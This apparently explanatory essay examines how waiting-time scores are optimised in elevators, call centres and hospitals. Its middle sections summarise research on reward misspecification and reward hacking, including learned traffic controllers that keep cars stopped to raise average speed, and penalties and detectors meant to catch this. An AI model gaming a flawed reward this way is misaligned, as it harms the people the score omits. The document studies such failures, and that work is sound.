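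The learned router also made people wait significantly longer than simple rules did. The ideal router had the same fault, so poor learning can't be the main reason. The reward didn't count waiting, and the method assigned each caller to a group on arrival, even if another suitable group became free first. Van Kempen and colleagues then changed the routing rule so that callers stayed in a shared queue until a suitable group was available. On a moderately busy day, this cut waits almost to those under first come, first served, with little loss of successful calls.

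The bank's records included no satisfaction scores, so the reward may count a call as successful when the agent confidently gave a wrong answer. It also favours agents who are reluctant to ask a colleague for help.

### Solving the problem and shortening the queue

A router that selects agents only by speed can make the queue longer. One agent might spend 5 minutes on a call and resolve 70% of problems, while another spends 6 minutes and resolves 95%. If unresolved callers call back and have the same chance of success each time, the first agent needs 5/0.7 = 7.1 minutes of work per solved problem and the second needs 6/0.95 = 6.3. Sending everyone to the quicker agent would therefore create more work in total.

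Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2026), in *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers*, include this effect in the reward. The manager gains value when an agent resolves a call and loses value for each transfer, each minute of waiting and each hang-up. If a pairing leads to a transfer with probability q, the immediate value of a finished call is

(1 − q) × r − q × f

where r is the value of resolving a call and f is the penalty for a transfer. With r = 10 and f = 4, a pairing that transfers 30% of callers is worth 5.8 points a call, and one that transfers 5% is worth 9.3. The router must also allow for the queues, since finishing a call shortens one queue and a transfer lengthens another.

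To find the best assignment of agents exactly, the router would need the future value of every combination of queue lengths. Ata and Kaşıkaralar's largest test has 26 kinds of call. If each queue could hold 0 to 10 callers, there would be more than 10²⁷ combinations. Their method therefore approximates the queues as quantities that vary continuously, which works best in large and busy centres. It divides the day into short intervals, works backwards from the end, and trains neural networks to estimate the future value at each step and how much one more caller of each kind would change it. The router uses these estimates to assign agents.

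In all three test problems, which Ata and Kaşıkaralar based on public data from a large US bank, this method did better than the best existing rule they could find. They measured success by total value, which depends on the points they assigned to a resolution, a transfer and a minute of waiting. Only about 2.6% of the bank's callers needed a second agent, so better matching could prevent few transfers there. Other centres may have more to gain. Ata and Kaşıkaralar cite a study of a comparable bank where, for a single type of call, some agents transferred 3.8% of callers and others 36.9%.

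Some routers try to keep callers away from agents. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Which Channel to Ask My Question?*, trained one to suggest self-service or an app to callers to a financial technology company's hotline. The reward was +1 if the caller accepted the suggestion and −1 if they refused, with penalties for overloading the channels or leaving them unused. On 4.9 million logged requests from busy periods in 2018, the learned router moved 39.0% of callers off the hotline, compared with 21.6% for the company's existing rules.

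We can't tell from the logs whether people would have accepted suggestions they never received, so this result seems to depend on a neural network that predicts acceptance from details such as age, province, assets and credit limit. Liu and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign of satisfaction, but the router would also be rewarded if someone accepted because the hotline was slow, failed to solve the problem in the app and rang again the next day.

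None of these four routers handled live calls in the tests. Simulation is common in this field, as *Dynamic Scheduling of a Parallel-Server Queueing System* (2026) notes, and is a reasonable way to estimate waits before trying a new rule on real callers. But these tests provide no direct evidence on satisfaction, and at best they count a call as resolved if it was not transferred.

### When a machine answers at once

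With enough computing power, an automated agent, a program that talks to callers itself, can answer everyone immediately, removing the queue at the start of a call and scoring 100% on any service-level target. Callers still have to wait for a solution, though, and may also have to wait for a person.

If the automated agent takes b minutes and resolves a share r of calls, and the remaining callers wait h minutes for a person who needs s minutes to help them, the mean time to a solution is

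b + (1 − r) × (h + s)

Take a centre where people now hold for 10 minutes and then talk to someone for 6. It introduces an automated agent that takes 4 minutes and resolves 60% of calls. The result depends on what happens to the queue for a person:

| | Recorded wait for an answer | Time to a solution if the automated agent succeeds | Time to a solution if it fails | Mean time to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
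| No automated agent | 10 min | – | – | 16 min |
| Centre keeps its staff, hold falls to 2 min | 0 | 4 min | 12 min | 7.2 min |
| Centre cuts some staff, hold stays at 10 min | 0 | 4 min | 20 min | 10.4 min |
| Centre cuts more staff, hold rises to 20 min | 0 | 4 min | 30 min | 14.4 min |

In the first case with automation, everyone gains, including callers whose problems the automated agent doesn't solve. In the last, the mean is still lower than before, but 40% of callers need almost twice as long. The mean squared time to a solution rises from 256 to about 370 in that case, so a centre that judged itself by this measure would consider the change a loss. The recorded wait for an answer doesn't distinguish the three cases, because it is zero in all of them.

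These figures also show that an automated agent only has to resolve more than a quarter (4/16) of calls to save time on average, if the hold for a person stays at 10 minutes. That assumes it never wrongly tells callers that it has solved their problem. If it does, they may lose days before they find out and ring again.

Companies mostly report how many calls their automated agents answer. Entrepreneur's *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* reports that voice AI answers half of T-Mobile's customer service calls, but this figure doesn't show how many of those callers got what they needed.

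The IRS provides some independent evidence. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's January report, the agency sent about 35 million calls to voicebots in 2025. Its Level of Service measure excluded these calls unless the voicebot transferred them to a person. In surveys, about half of taxpayers found the refund-tracking bot helpful, and 40% found the bot for tracking amended returns helpful. If "helpful" means that the caller no longer needed a person, both bots could still have saved time on average. But some callers may find a bot helpful and still need a person, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who hang up.

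Automation seems to work best when the answer is already in a database. Taxpayers used the agency's online refund tracker about 346 million times in the 2026 filing season, and the Advocate credits such tools with reducing the need to call. They are less useful when the agency has frozen a refund. The taxpayer can learn at once that the refund is late, but may still have to phone the identity line, where staff answered only 19% of calls.

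The IRS also uses written chat, which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). FedScoop reports that the auditors found taxpayers were getting good service from both human and automated chat. The Trusted Professional reports that they also found 29 chatbot responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or didn't recognise the inquiry. Such failures could lead people to file incorrect returns or contact the agency again. The IRS had set no targets for chat, which it still classed as a pilot after nearly nine years, so the auditors could not have used its targets to measure how often that happened.

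Human agents make mistakes too. For another audit, TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines from early 2025. They judged that 52 of the callers (26%) did not receive good service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. This result isn't directly comparable with the voicebot surveys, because auditors judged the human calls and taxpayers judged the bots, but it does mean that callers who reach a person may still not get their problem solved.

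### A trial at Taobao

A randomised trial at the Chinese shopping site Taobao provides better evidence on what happens when automated and human agents work together. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes the trial, which Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and colleagues studied in August 2024. It ran for 17 days and covered 680,676 customer service chats. Of the 647 workers, 345 handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an automated agent on chats that a language model judged suitable for it, and handled the rest themselves. Fewer than 10% of chats were suitable.

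The automated agent made service faster overall but did not improve its quality. Customers with suitable chats were served faster but did not have a better experience. The clearest benefit went to customers whose chats the agent took no part in. They got slightly faster service and gave higher ratings, probably because the workers had more time for them. A company would miss this benefit if it judged the agent only by the agent's own chats, and would lose it if it cut staff to match the lighter workload.

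When a worker took over an inquiry that the automated agent couldn't handle, the chat took a little longer but quality didn't drop. When the system called in a worker because the customer was frustrated or sceptical, the outcome was usually bad. Lu thinks that frustration is hard to reverse, and that workers make less effort because they know this. However, the trial didn't control which customers became frustrated, so some of those chats might have gone badly even if a person had handled them from the start.

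Lu concludes that the technology is far from able to fully automate customer service, and notes that the payments company Klarna replaced most of its representatives with AI in 2024 but later brought people back. Both cases began with the language models of 2024. Newer models can handle many more inquiries, so the share of suitable chats at Taobao is out of date. The finding about frustrated customers may last longer, because it depends less on the model's abilities than on how customers feel by the time they reach a person.

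How an automated agent introduces itself may also affect how people experience a call. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025), registered in November 2025, describes a field experiment in which an AI phone agent arranges appointments for a large technology company. Some people hear only the agent's name and the purpose of the call, while others also hear why the company is using AI. The experiment tests whether this explanation improves the quality of the conversation, which could change even if the length of the call doesn't.

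## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Every score in the last two sections leaves something out, but most follow people's interests to some degree. Whether a more powerful controller does more good with the same score depends on why the score and people's interests differ. If the difference is due to chance, a more powerful search usually still helps, though by less than the score indicates. If the score omits something that the controller can sacrifice, a more powerful controller can leave people worse off than a weak one.

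### Picking the luckiest controller

Suppose an engineer trains 100 elevator controllers and tests each on one simulated morning. A controller's score is how many seconds shorter its mean wait is than the average across all 100. Part of the score comes from how good the controller's decision rule (its policy) is, and the rest from how well that morning's passengers happened to suit it.

Call the true value V, the luck N and the score S = V + N. Suppose V and N are independent, and both follow a normal curve with mean zero and the same variance. Then the expected true value of a controller that scores s is

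E[V | S = s] = s/2

V and N have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum, s, would expect each to be half of it. If the variances differ, the expected true value is s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)).

If V and N each have a standard deviation of one second, picking the best scorer gives these results on average:

| Controllers tested | Score of the best scorer | Its true value | True value of the best, if tests had no error |
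|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 100 | 3.5 s | 1.8 s | 2.5 s |
| 10,000 | 5.4 s | 2.7 s | 3.9 s |

As the engineer tests more candidates, the gap between score and true value widens, but the chosen controller keeps getting better for passengers. Running the winner on fresh mornings gives an unbiased estimate of its value. Testing every candidate on four mornings instead of one cuts the variance due to luck to a quarter, so the true value becomes four-fifths of the score.

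Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a bug in the simulator gives one controller in a thousand a score of exactly 100 seconds, regardless of its true value. An engineer who tests ten controllers has only a 1% chance of triggering the bug. If the engineer tests 10,000, at least one will almost certainly trigger it, and the winner will be no better on average than a controller picked at random, so the larger search gives the worse result. Testing on new mornings in the same simulator wouldn't help, because the bug would still be there.

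### Trading away what nobody scores

An omission can do harm even when nobody makes a measurement error. Suppose a controller can cut the mean wait by x seconds if cars make detours to collect people, and the detours add x²/20 seconds to the mean ride. If passengers mind riding and waiting equally, they gain x − x²/20 seconds overall:

| Waiting saved | Riding added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.25 s | 3.75 s |
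| 10 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 20 s | 20 s | 0 |
| 30 s | 45 s | −15 s |

A controller rewarded only for shorter waits would choose the last row, though a weaker one that saved only the first ten seconds of waiting would serve passengers better. But if passengers' waiting weight is 2, the last row leaves them better off than they were at the start, by the equivalent of 2 × 30 − 45 = 15 seconds of riding. We can tell from the logs how much riding the controller added, but not which waiting weight fits the passengers.

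Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an objective must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine receives a fixed score that covers only some of these features and rises with each one it covers. The machine then changes the world step by step until the score is as high as possible.

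Their main theorem needs two conditions. The first is that if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or something the person dislikes. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each further second cut from the wait adds more riding time than the last. The second is that some unscored feature can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whichever features the score omits and however well it weights the others.

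When the machine has reached the highest score that keeps the person at or above the chosen level of welfare, it can still raise the score by taking a little more from the unscored feature and spending the freed resources on a scored one. Any higher score must leave the person below that level, so the highest score of all does too.

The theorem describes the end result of optimisation but not how soon harm begins. Crites and Barto's elevator controller shortened rides even though its reward counted only waits. If the older controllers were wasting car time, a better one could shorten both waits and rides until no waste was left. Crites and Barto also required a car to stop wherever a passenger wants to get off, which limits how bad a ride can become and so weakens the second condition.

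Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold every unscored feature constant. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the score weights the other features correctly, but someone has to identify the unscored features first. The second is to keep updating the score so that it always covers the features in which a small improvement currently matters most. This works if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it can be wasteful, it might ruin an unscored feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

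### Cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable controllers do more damage with a flawed reward. In one simulation, cars on a slip road merge into highway traffic. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned controller sets the acceleration of the others, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys and gentle acceleration, but they rewarded the controller for the average speed of all the cars.

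Small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed its traffic slightly. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, since the highway had far more cars than the slip road. But the average journey became much longer, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

Suppose 18 cars on the highway and two on the slip road each have ten miles to go. If the two merge, everyone drives at 40 miles an hour and arrives in 15 minutes. If the two stop and stay on the slip road, the other 18 drive at 50 and arrive in 12 minutes. The average speed rises from 40 to 45, but the two stopped cars never arrive. Each stopped car lowers the average speed only by its own small share, while its journey time has no upper limit.

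Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards across four simulations, including ones of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the nine, larger networks did worse at the real goal. In four of those five cases, networks beyond a certain size adopted a different strategy, and their performance on the real goal suddenly collapsed. Tests on smaller networks would have given engineers little warning.

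The type of flaw seems to matter. Four of the rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these did harm as the networks grew. The other five replaced one quantity with another or covered only part of the system, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the rewards that did no harm here may still do harm in other conditions. In the video game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no trouble in larger networks but did harm after longer training. Still, the pattern gives engineers some reason to worry more about whether the score omits some of the people waiting than about whether to square the waits.

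Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful controllers by comparing their choices with those of a trusted one. For the merging cars, they tested three measures of the difference. When one harmful and one acceptable controller were compared, the harmful one scored as more suspicious 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, depending on the measure, against 50% for guessing.

### Staying close to the old controller

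Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Correlated Proxies* why checking that a score and the real goal usually rise and fall together isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations that arise under some existing policy. They define reward hacking as a controller trained on the proxy getting less true reward than that policy.

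Average speed passes the check in the merging simulation when the cars drive like people. People almost never stop on a slip road indefinitely, so their driving provides no evidence about what happens to speed and journey times when a car does. The correlation depends on how the cars are driven, and Pan and colleagues found a *negative* one in their merging simulation when they calculated it from runs of their learned controllers.

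Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for this. If gains are in standard deviations under the existing policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

where D measures how differently the new controller spends its time. To calculate D, take each situation and the action chosen in it, square the change in how often the pair occurs, divide by how often it occurred before, and add up the results.

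Suppose the old elevator controller keeps someone waiting on the top floor for over three minutes during 1% of its decisions. If a new controller doubles this to 2% and is otherwise the same, D is about 0.01. With r = 0.8, the proxy has to improve by only 0.06 standard deviations to guarantee a true gain. If the new controller raises the share to 11%, D is about 1, and the proxy has to improve by 0.6 standard deviations. The guarantee requires a much larger proxy improvement when a controller makes a rare situation common.

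The remedy is to subtract a penalty based on D from the reward during training. In the merging simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues got these typical results over five training runs:

| Controller | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitates human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

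With the penalty, training on the flawed reward produced 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which an engineer with only a proxy couldn't do. The strongest penalty they tried would be a cautious choice, because it is at least as strong as their theory recommends for any correlation. It gave −1.85, about a third of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, even the best strength of the same penalty achieved about a tenth.

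They advise engineers to compare the situations a controller gets into instead of its individual decisions. In the insulin simulation, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the old one, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a dispatcher that was only slightly slower to serve the top floor might leave a permanent queue there.

A controller that has to stay close to an old one may also miss improvements. Most of the improvement in the Amsterdam elevator study seems to have come from sending two cars to one call. If the old controller had never done that, D would be infinite and the formula would give no guarantee.

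### A crude target that probably saved lives

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the requirement to 95%. The limit applied to the whole stay in the emergency department, including examination and treatment. Like a call centre's service level, the target didn't measure how far a patient's stay exceeded the limit, and it didn't measure whether the treatment worked.

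Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) nevertheless estimate in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the target prevented many deaths. Hospitals had strong reasons to meet it. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% mark in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

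The target applied to all of England, and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before it began, so Gruber and colleagues had no obvious comparison. Their records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 showed a large spike in departures just before four hours. To estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target, they drew a smooth curve through the distribution of stays, leaving out those between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes, where they thought the target had its effect. By this estimate, the target shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then.

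Deaths were harder to compare because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose 100 patients leave shortly before four hours, of whom 70 would have left by then anyway and 30 would have stayed longer. If the smooth curves predict death rates of 2% and 3% for these groups, the expected rate for all 100 is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% = 2.3%. If the actual rate is only 2%, the difference is attributed to the target.

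With this method, Gruber and colleagues found that 14% fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days. After a year the reduction was 3%, mostly because many more patients had died by then from any cause. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in total in 2012–13. It puts the cost at £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, roughly what the health service routinely pays for treatments.

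The target also changed medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, some of them seemingly only to meet the target. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. The extra admissions could in principle explain the lower death rate, but deaths fell most in the groups of patients whose stays fell most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. VoxEU cautions that these comparisons between groups don't prove what caused the fall.

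The estimate also assumes that the patients staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If staff hurried the healthier ones, the method would credit the target with preventing deaths that were never likely. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in age and other recorded characteristics, but doctors can see things that the records don't contain. Other evidence is mixed. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites two years of complete English data linking waits well beyond four hours to more deaths among admitted patients. A study of 16 hospitals in Australia found that a similar rule reduced overcrowding, but Open Forum reports that the rule's effect on deaths within 30 days remains unsettled.

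### Gaming the same target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the target's early years less favourably. In the official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. But some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which delayed the start of the clock and left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. To meet a separate limit on waits for a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

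In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Gaming may explain part of this gap, but patients were reporting a perceived wait, and people in other studies have often overestimated how long they waited.

Bevan and Hood also list the spike at four hours as a sign of gaming, while Gruber and colleagues use the same kind of spike to estimate how many lives the target saved. Both can be right, since staff may have rushed patients out at 3 hours 55 minutes just to meet the target, and some of those patients may have lived because they reached a ward an hour earlier. False records probably account for little of the later spike. Gruber and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns in the last digit of recorded times and estimated that hospitals had miscoded less than 1% of them. But this test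 wouldn't detect a patient waiting in an ambulance before the clock started.

Bevan and Hood discuss another waiting target that had a much worse result. A major hospital met its limit on waits for *new* eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

In the emergency departments, delay was dangerous for some patients, so shortening stays almost inevitably helped some of them. The main cost left out of the target was money for tests and beds. At the eye clinic, new and follow-up patients competed for the same appointments, so the hospital could improve its score by withholding care from people who might go blind without it. The clinic fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model closely, although managers rather than a learned controller did the optimising.

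### Where to expect a large gap

Elevators seem to be one of the safer places to train a controller on waiting time, because the dispatcher can't turn passengers away and rules about where cars must stop protect people once they are on board. The greater risk is to someone on a rarely used floor, who is much like a driver stuck on the slip road.

Suppose 900 people use the elevators in an hour and wait about 17 seconds each. Making one woman wait ten minutes adds about two-thirds of a second to the mean wait. If that saves everyone else one second, the mean still falls, so a controller trained to minimise the mean will leave her waiting. Squaring the waits would give her ten minutes enough weight to prevent this, provided that the controller counts her wait before it ends. If it counts only completed waits, it can avoid the penalty by never picking her up.

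A telephone line offers more ways to improve the score without improving the service, because a system that chooses when to offer callbacks or play the full-lines message influences which waits the score includes. If callbacks count as zero wait, a powerful controller could learn to push callers towards them long before it found a better way to match callers with agents. Managers can reduce this risk without knowing exactly how much people dislike waiting. They can time every caller until someone solves the problem, or prevent the controller from making decisions about callbacks.

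A controller can recover the time a badly run queue wastes without making anyone worse off, so the first gains in the score are likely to be real. Later gains are more likely to come from worsening something the score omits. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues reported suggest that engineers can't rely on a good record from earlier versions to tell them when this begins. Engineers who replace a building's controller with a much more powerful one should check ride times and the longest waits again, even if every previous upgrade improved both.

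## Finding out what people would trade for a shorter wait

If a new controller shortens waits but lengthens rides, an engineer can't judge it without knowing how many seconds of riding passengers would accept to avoid one second of waiting. This number is the passengers' waiting weight. The elevator rewards described earlier set it at one or at infinity, and neither value came from asking passengers. Researchers can try to estimate it from people's ratings of their waits, their choices between imaginary journeys, their choices between real ones, or how long they wait before giving up.

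### Ratings, choices and hang-ups

Ratings can capture how a wait feels from one moment to the next, including the effect of things passengers can't choose, such as a dull lobby. But they have no natural units. A passenger who rates waiting 6 and riding 3 wouldn't necessarily ride for two minutes to avoid waiting for one, and another passenger's 6 may describe a milder feeling.

Ratings can also reflect something other than discomfort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and Yin, 2026), people used a language model that started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Participants took a delay as a sign that the model was deliberating, although long delays sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability. They were rating the answers,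 not the waits, but someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that people like to wait.

Researchers can compare waiting with riding on one scale by looking at which journeys people choose. With imaginary journeys, researchers can offer any combination of waiting and riding, but people don't have to go through the wait they choose. Real choices have consequences, but researchers have to know what people thought they were choosing between. Suppose a caller can hold for 20 minutes or get a callback in 60. If the caller takes the callback, a minute of waiting for it must be less than a third as bad as a minute on hold. The Social Security Administration's callers make a similar choice millions of times a year, but the agency doesn't tell them how long the callback will take, so researchers can learn much less from their choices.

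Hang-ups are the easiest evidence to collect because call centres already record them, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Someone may hang up because they hate waiting, because they didn't much need the answer, or because they expected to wait another hour.

### A survey of elevator journeys

Elevator passengers rarely get to choose between a short wait and a short ride, so the most direct evidence of their preferences comes from hypothetical situations. *Your Lift Journey* (2016), by Bird, Peters and colleagues, reports an online survey of 278 people. The first question showed four animations, of waiting, travelling, a first stop for other passengers and a second stop. People chose one of four cartoon faces, from happy to sad, to show how each would make them feel. Travelling got the happiest ratings, followed by waiting, the first stop and the second stop.

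The survey then offered three journeys that each took 60 seconds in total. Only 13% of people chose the one with a 2-second wait, while 44% chose a 15-second wait and 44% a 30-second wait. Next, people could keep the journey they had chosen or switch to one that was ten seconds faster overall but had a longer wait. The published percentages and test results imply these counts:

| First choice | Faster journey offered | Kept first choice | Switched | Keeping it makes sense if the waiting weight is |
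|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 15 s, ride 45 s | Wait 30 s, ride 20 s | 75 | 36 | above 1.67 |
| Wait 30 s, ride 30 s | Wait 40 s, ride 10 s | 58 | 53 | above 2 |
| Wait 2 s, ride 58 s | Wait 15 s, ride 35 s | 14 | 17 | above 1.77 |

In all, 147 of 253 people (58%) kept the shorter wait and turned down the faster journey.

Bird and colleagues report a statistically significant preference in each of the three groups, but their tests don't support this. The published test values match a test of whether the average answer differs from zero, with staying coded as 1 and switching as 2. The average must differ from zero because the lowest possible answer is 1. Only the 75 to 36 result differs clearly from an even split, and the other two could be due to chance.

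The ratings in the first question have a similar problem. The paper reports that all four parts of the journey differed significantly from one another, but it gives a p-value of 0.975 for waiting against the first stop, which would mean no detectable difference. Unless that is a misprint, the survey supports only the weaker claim that people disliked a first stop at least about as much as waiting, and a second stop more.

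The choices are also hard to reconcile with any fixed waiting weight. Write w for the weight, and measure the cost of a journey in seconds of riding:

cost = w × wait + ride

When every journey takes 60 seconds, people with a weight above 1 should choose the 2-second wait, and those with a weight below 1 the 30-second wait. The 15-second wait is never the single best option. Of the people who answered both questions, 133, more than half, chose 15 or 30 seconds and then refused a faster journey. Their answers fit the formula even less well, because the first requires a weight of 1 or less and the second requires at least 1.67.

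These people may still have been consistent. Suppose each of the first 15 seconds of waiting is half as bad as a second of riding, and each later one is twice as bad. The journey with a 15-second wait is then as bad as 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 seconds of riding, compared with 59 for a 2-second wait and 67.5 for a 30-second one. The faster journey comes to 7.5 + 30 + 20 = 57.5, so it makes sense to refuse it in favor of the 15-second wait. Under these weights, the badness of a wait is a convex function of its length, the general shape that elevator engineers assumed when they squared the waits. Bird and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people are content with a wait that seems appropriate but disagree about what is appropriate.

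People may instead have repeated their first answer out of habit, or avoided the 2-second wait because a 58-second ride sounded like a slow car that stopped at every floor.

A later question did specify the number of stops. All four journeys again took 60 seconds, and those with shorter waits had more stops. People who had chosen a 15-second wait before now typically chose to wait 30 seconds and make one stop rather than wait 15 seconds and make two. Most of the same group had refused to wait those extra 15 seconds for a journey ten seconds faster. If we take the answers at face value, someone who gave both would rather avoid one stop than save ten seconds. But the typical answer among people who had first chosen 2 seconds also moved towards the middle of the range, which could happen if some of them were choosing carelessly.

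When people were asked about proportions instead of seconds, they wanted on average to spend somewhat less time waiting than travelling. Bird and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for waiting to take up nearly a third of the journey, compared with a quarter in an earlier rule of thumb.

The survey reached respondents through email and social media and collected no personal details, so we don't know how many worked in the elevator industry. Respondents also saw their options side by side, which passengers don't. Someone who would gladly wait longer for a car that makes no stops will be annoyed by the same wait if they haven't been told about the benefit. People may also choose differently on real journeys than on imagined ones. The paper cites an experiment by Levinson and colleagues on waiting and travelling by car, in which people who read the scenarios on a computer gave significantly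 different answers from those who experienced them in a driving simulator.

The same paper mentions one study of a real choice. In 1981, Van Houten and colleagues made an elevator's doors respond more slowly, and more people took the stairs. This is good evidence that delay matters to passengers, but the slower doors lengthened both the wait and the ride, so we can't use the result to set a weight for waiting alone.

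### Thirty plus thirty, or fifteen plus fifty

Three years before the survey, two engineers at the elevator company ThyssenKrupp had described the choice that a dispatcher faces. Smith and Gerstenmeyer (2013), in *A review of Waiting Time, Journey Time and Quality of Service*, compared a 30-second wait and a 30-second ride with a 15-second wait and a 50-second ride. The second journey is five seconds longer overall but has half the wait. It costs the passenger less when

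15w + 50 < 30w + 30

or when w is more than 20/15, about 1.33. Smith and Gerstenmeyer said that the answer depends on how painful each kind of time is, and that only research could settle it.

Transport planners have done much of this research for buses and trains. They have long counted a minute of waiting as two minutes of travel. *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway* (Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral, 2026) analyses 2,872 estimates of this and related weights from 606 studies in 52 countries. The results support lowering the weight for waiting to 1.75 if planners rely on real choices, or to 1.50 if they rely on hypothetical ones. Across the kinds of travel time, real choices nearly always gave higher weights than hypothetical ones. Perhaps people underestimate how unpleasant waiting is when they only imagine it. Or perhaps something else about frequent services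 attracts passengers, and analysts studying real choices attribute that attraction to the shorter wait.

The weights so far lead to different decisions:

| Source of the weight | Waiting weight | Cost of 30 + 30 | Cost of 15 + 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing planning practice | 2 | 90 | 80 |
| Wardman and colleagues, real choices | 1.75 | 82.5 | 76.25 |
| Wardman and colleagues, hypothetical choices | 1.50 | 75 | 72.5 |
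| Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet's elevator reward | 1 | 60 | 65 |
| Stress slopes from Shiomi et al. | about 0.83 | 55 | 62.5 |

The last row assumes that an extra point of stress is equally bad in the lobby and in the car.

All three transport weights favour the shorter wait, but they may not apply to elevators. They compare waiting with ordinary travel, and many bus and train passengers sit. *Twenty Years of Rail Crowding Valuation Studies* combines 208 valuations from British research and finds that, on average, people count a minute of standing in a crowded train as 2.32 minutes of travel. If a minute in an elevator counted the same, and a minute of waiting counted as 1.75, the waiting weight would be 1.75/2.32, or 0.75, and the dispatcher should choose the longer wait. Standing for 50 seconds is surely easier than standing for half an hour, so the weight for elevators is probably higher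 than 0.75, but it could well be below 1.33.

The number of stops may matter more than the exact weight. At the highest of the three transport weights, the second journey is better by the equivalent of only ten seconds of riding. If its longer ride includes one more stop, and passengers mind that stop as much as another ten seconds in the car, the advantage disappears. Some answers to the elevator survey suggest that they mind a stop more than this, but the evidence is weak.

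### What a hang-up reveals

Callers who give up make a choice with real consequences. To work out what it reveals, let r be the value of getting through, c the cost of each further minute on hold, and p the caller's estimate of the chance that someone will answer in the next minute. If that chance isn't going to improve, staying on the line is worthwhile only while

p × r > c

Suppose a caller joins a phone queue believing he has a 10% chance of being answered in any given minute. After ten minutes on hold, he lowers his estimate to 5% and hangs up. If getting through is worth r to him, avoiding a minute on hold is worth between 0.05r and 0.1r. He therefore values getting through as much as avoiding 10 to 20 minutes on hold.

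*Structural Estimation of Callers' Delay Sensitivity in Call Centers* (Akşin, Ata and colleagues, 2013) models callers as people who decide after each period of waiting whether to hang up or stay on the line. A researcher can then estimate how much callers dislike waiting and how much they value getting through, by finding the values that make the recorded hang-ups most probable. These estimates are more useful than a plain count of hang-ups when a manager changes the order in which agents answer calls. The old hang-up rates no longer apply, because callers' chances of getting through have changed. But their dislike of waiting and the value they place on getting through may not have changed, and if so, the model can still predict who will leave.

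But we can learn only the ratio of c to r from the man's decision, because he would hang up at the same moment if both were twice as large. Someone who calls about a lost pension payment may stay on the line for two hours and hate every minute. A scheduler that treated staying on the line as a sign of patience would put that caller behind people who needed help less.

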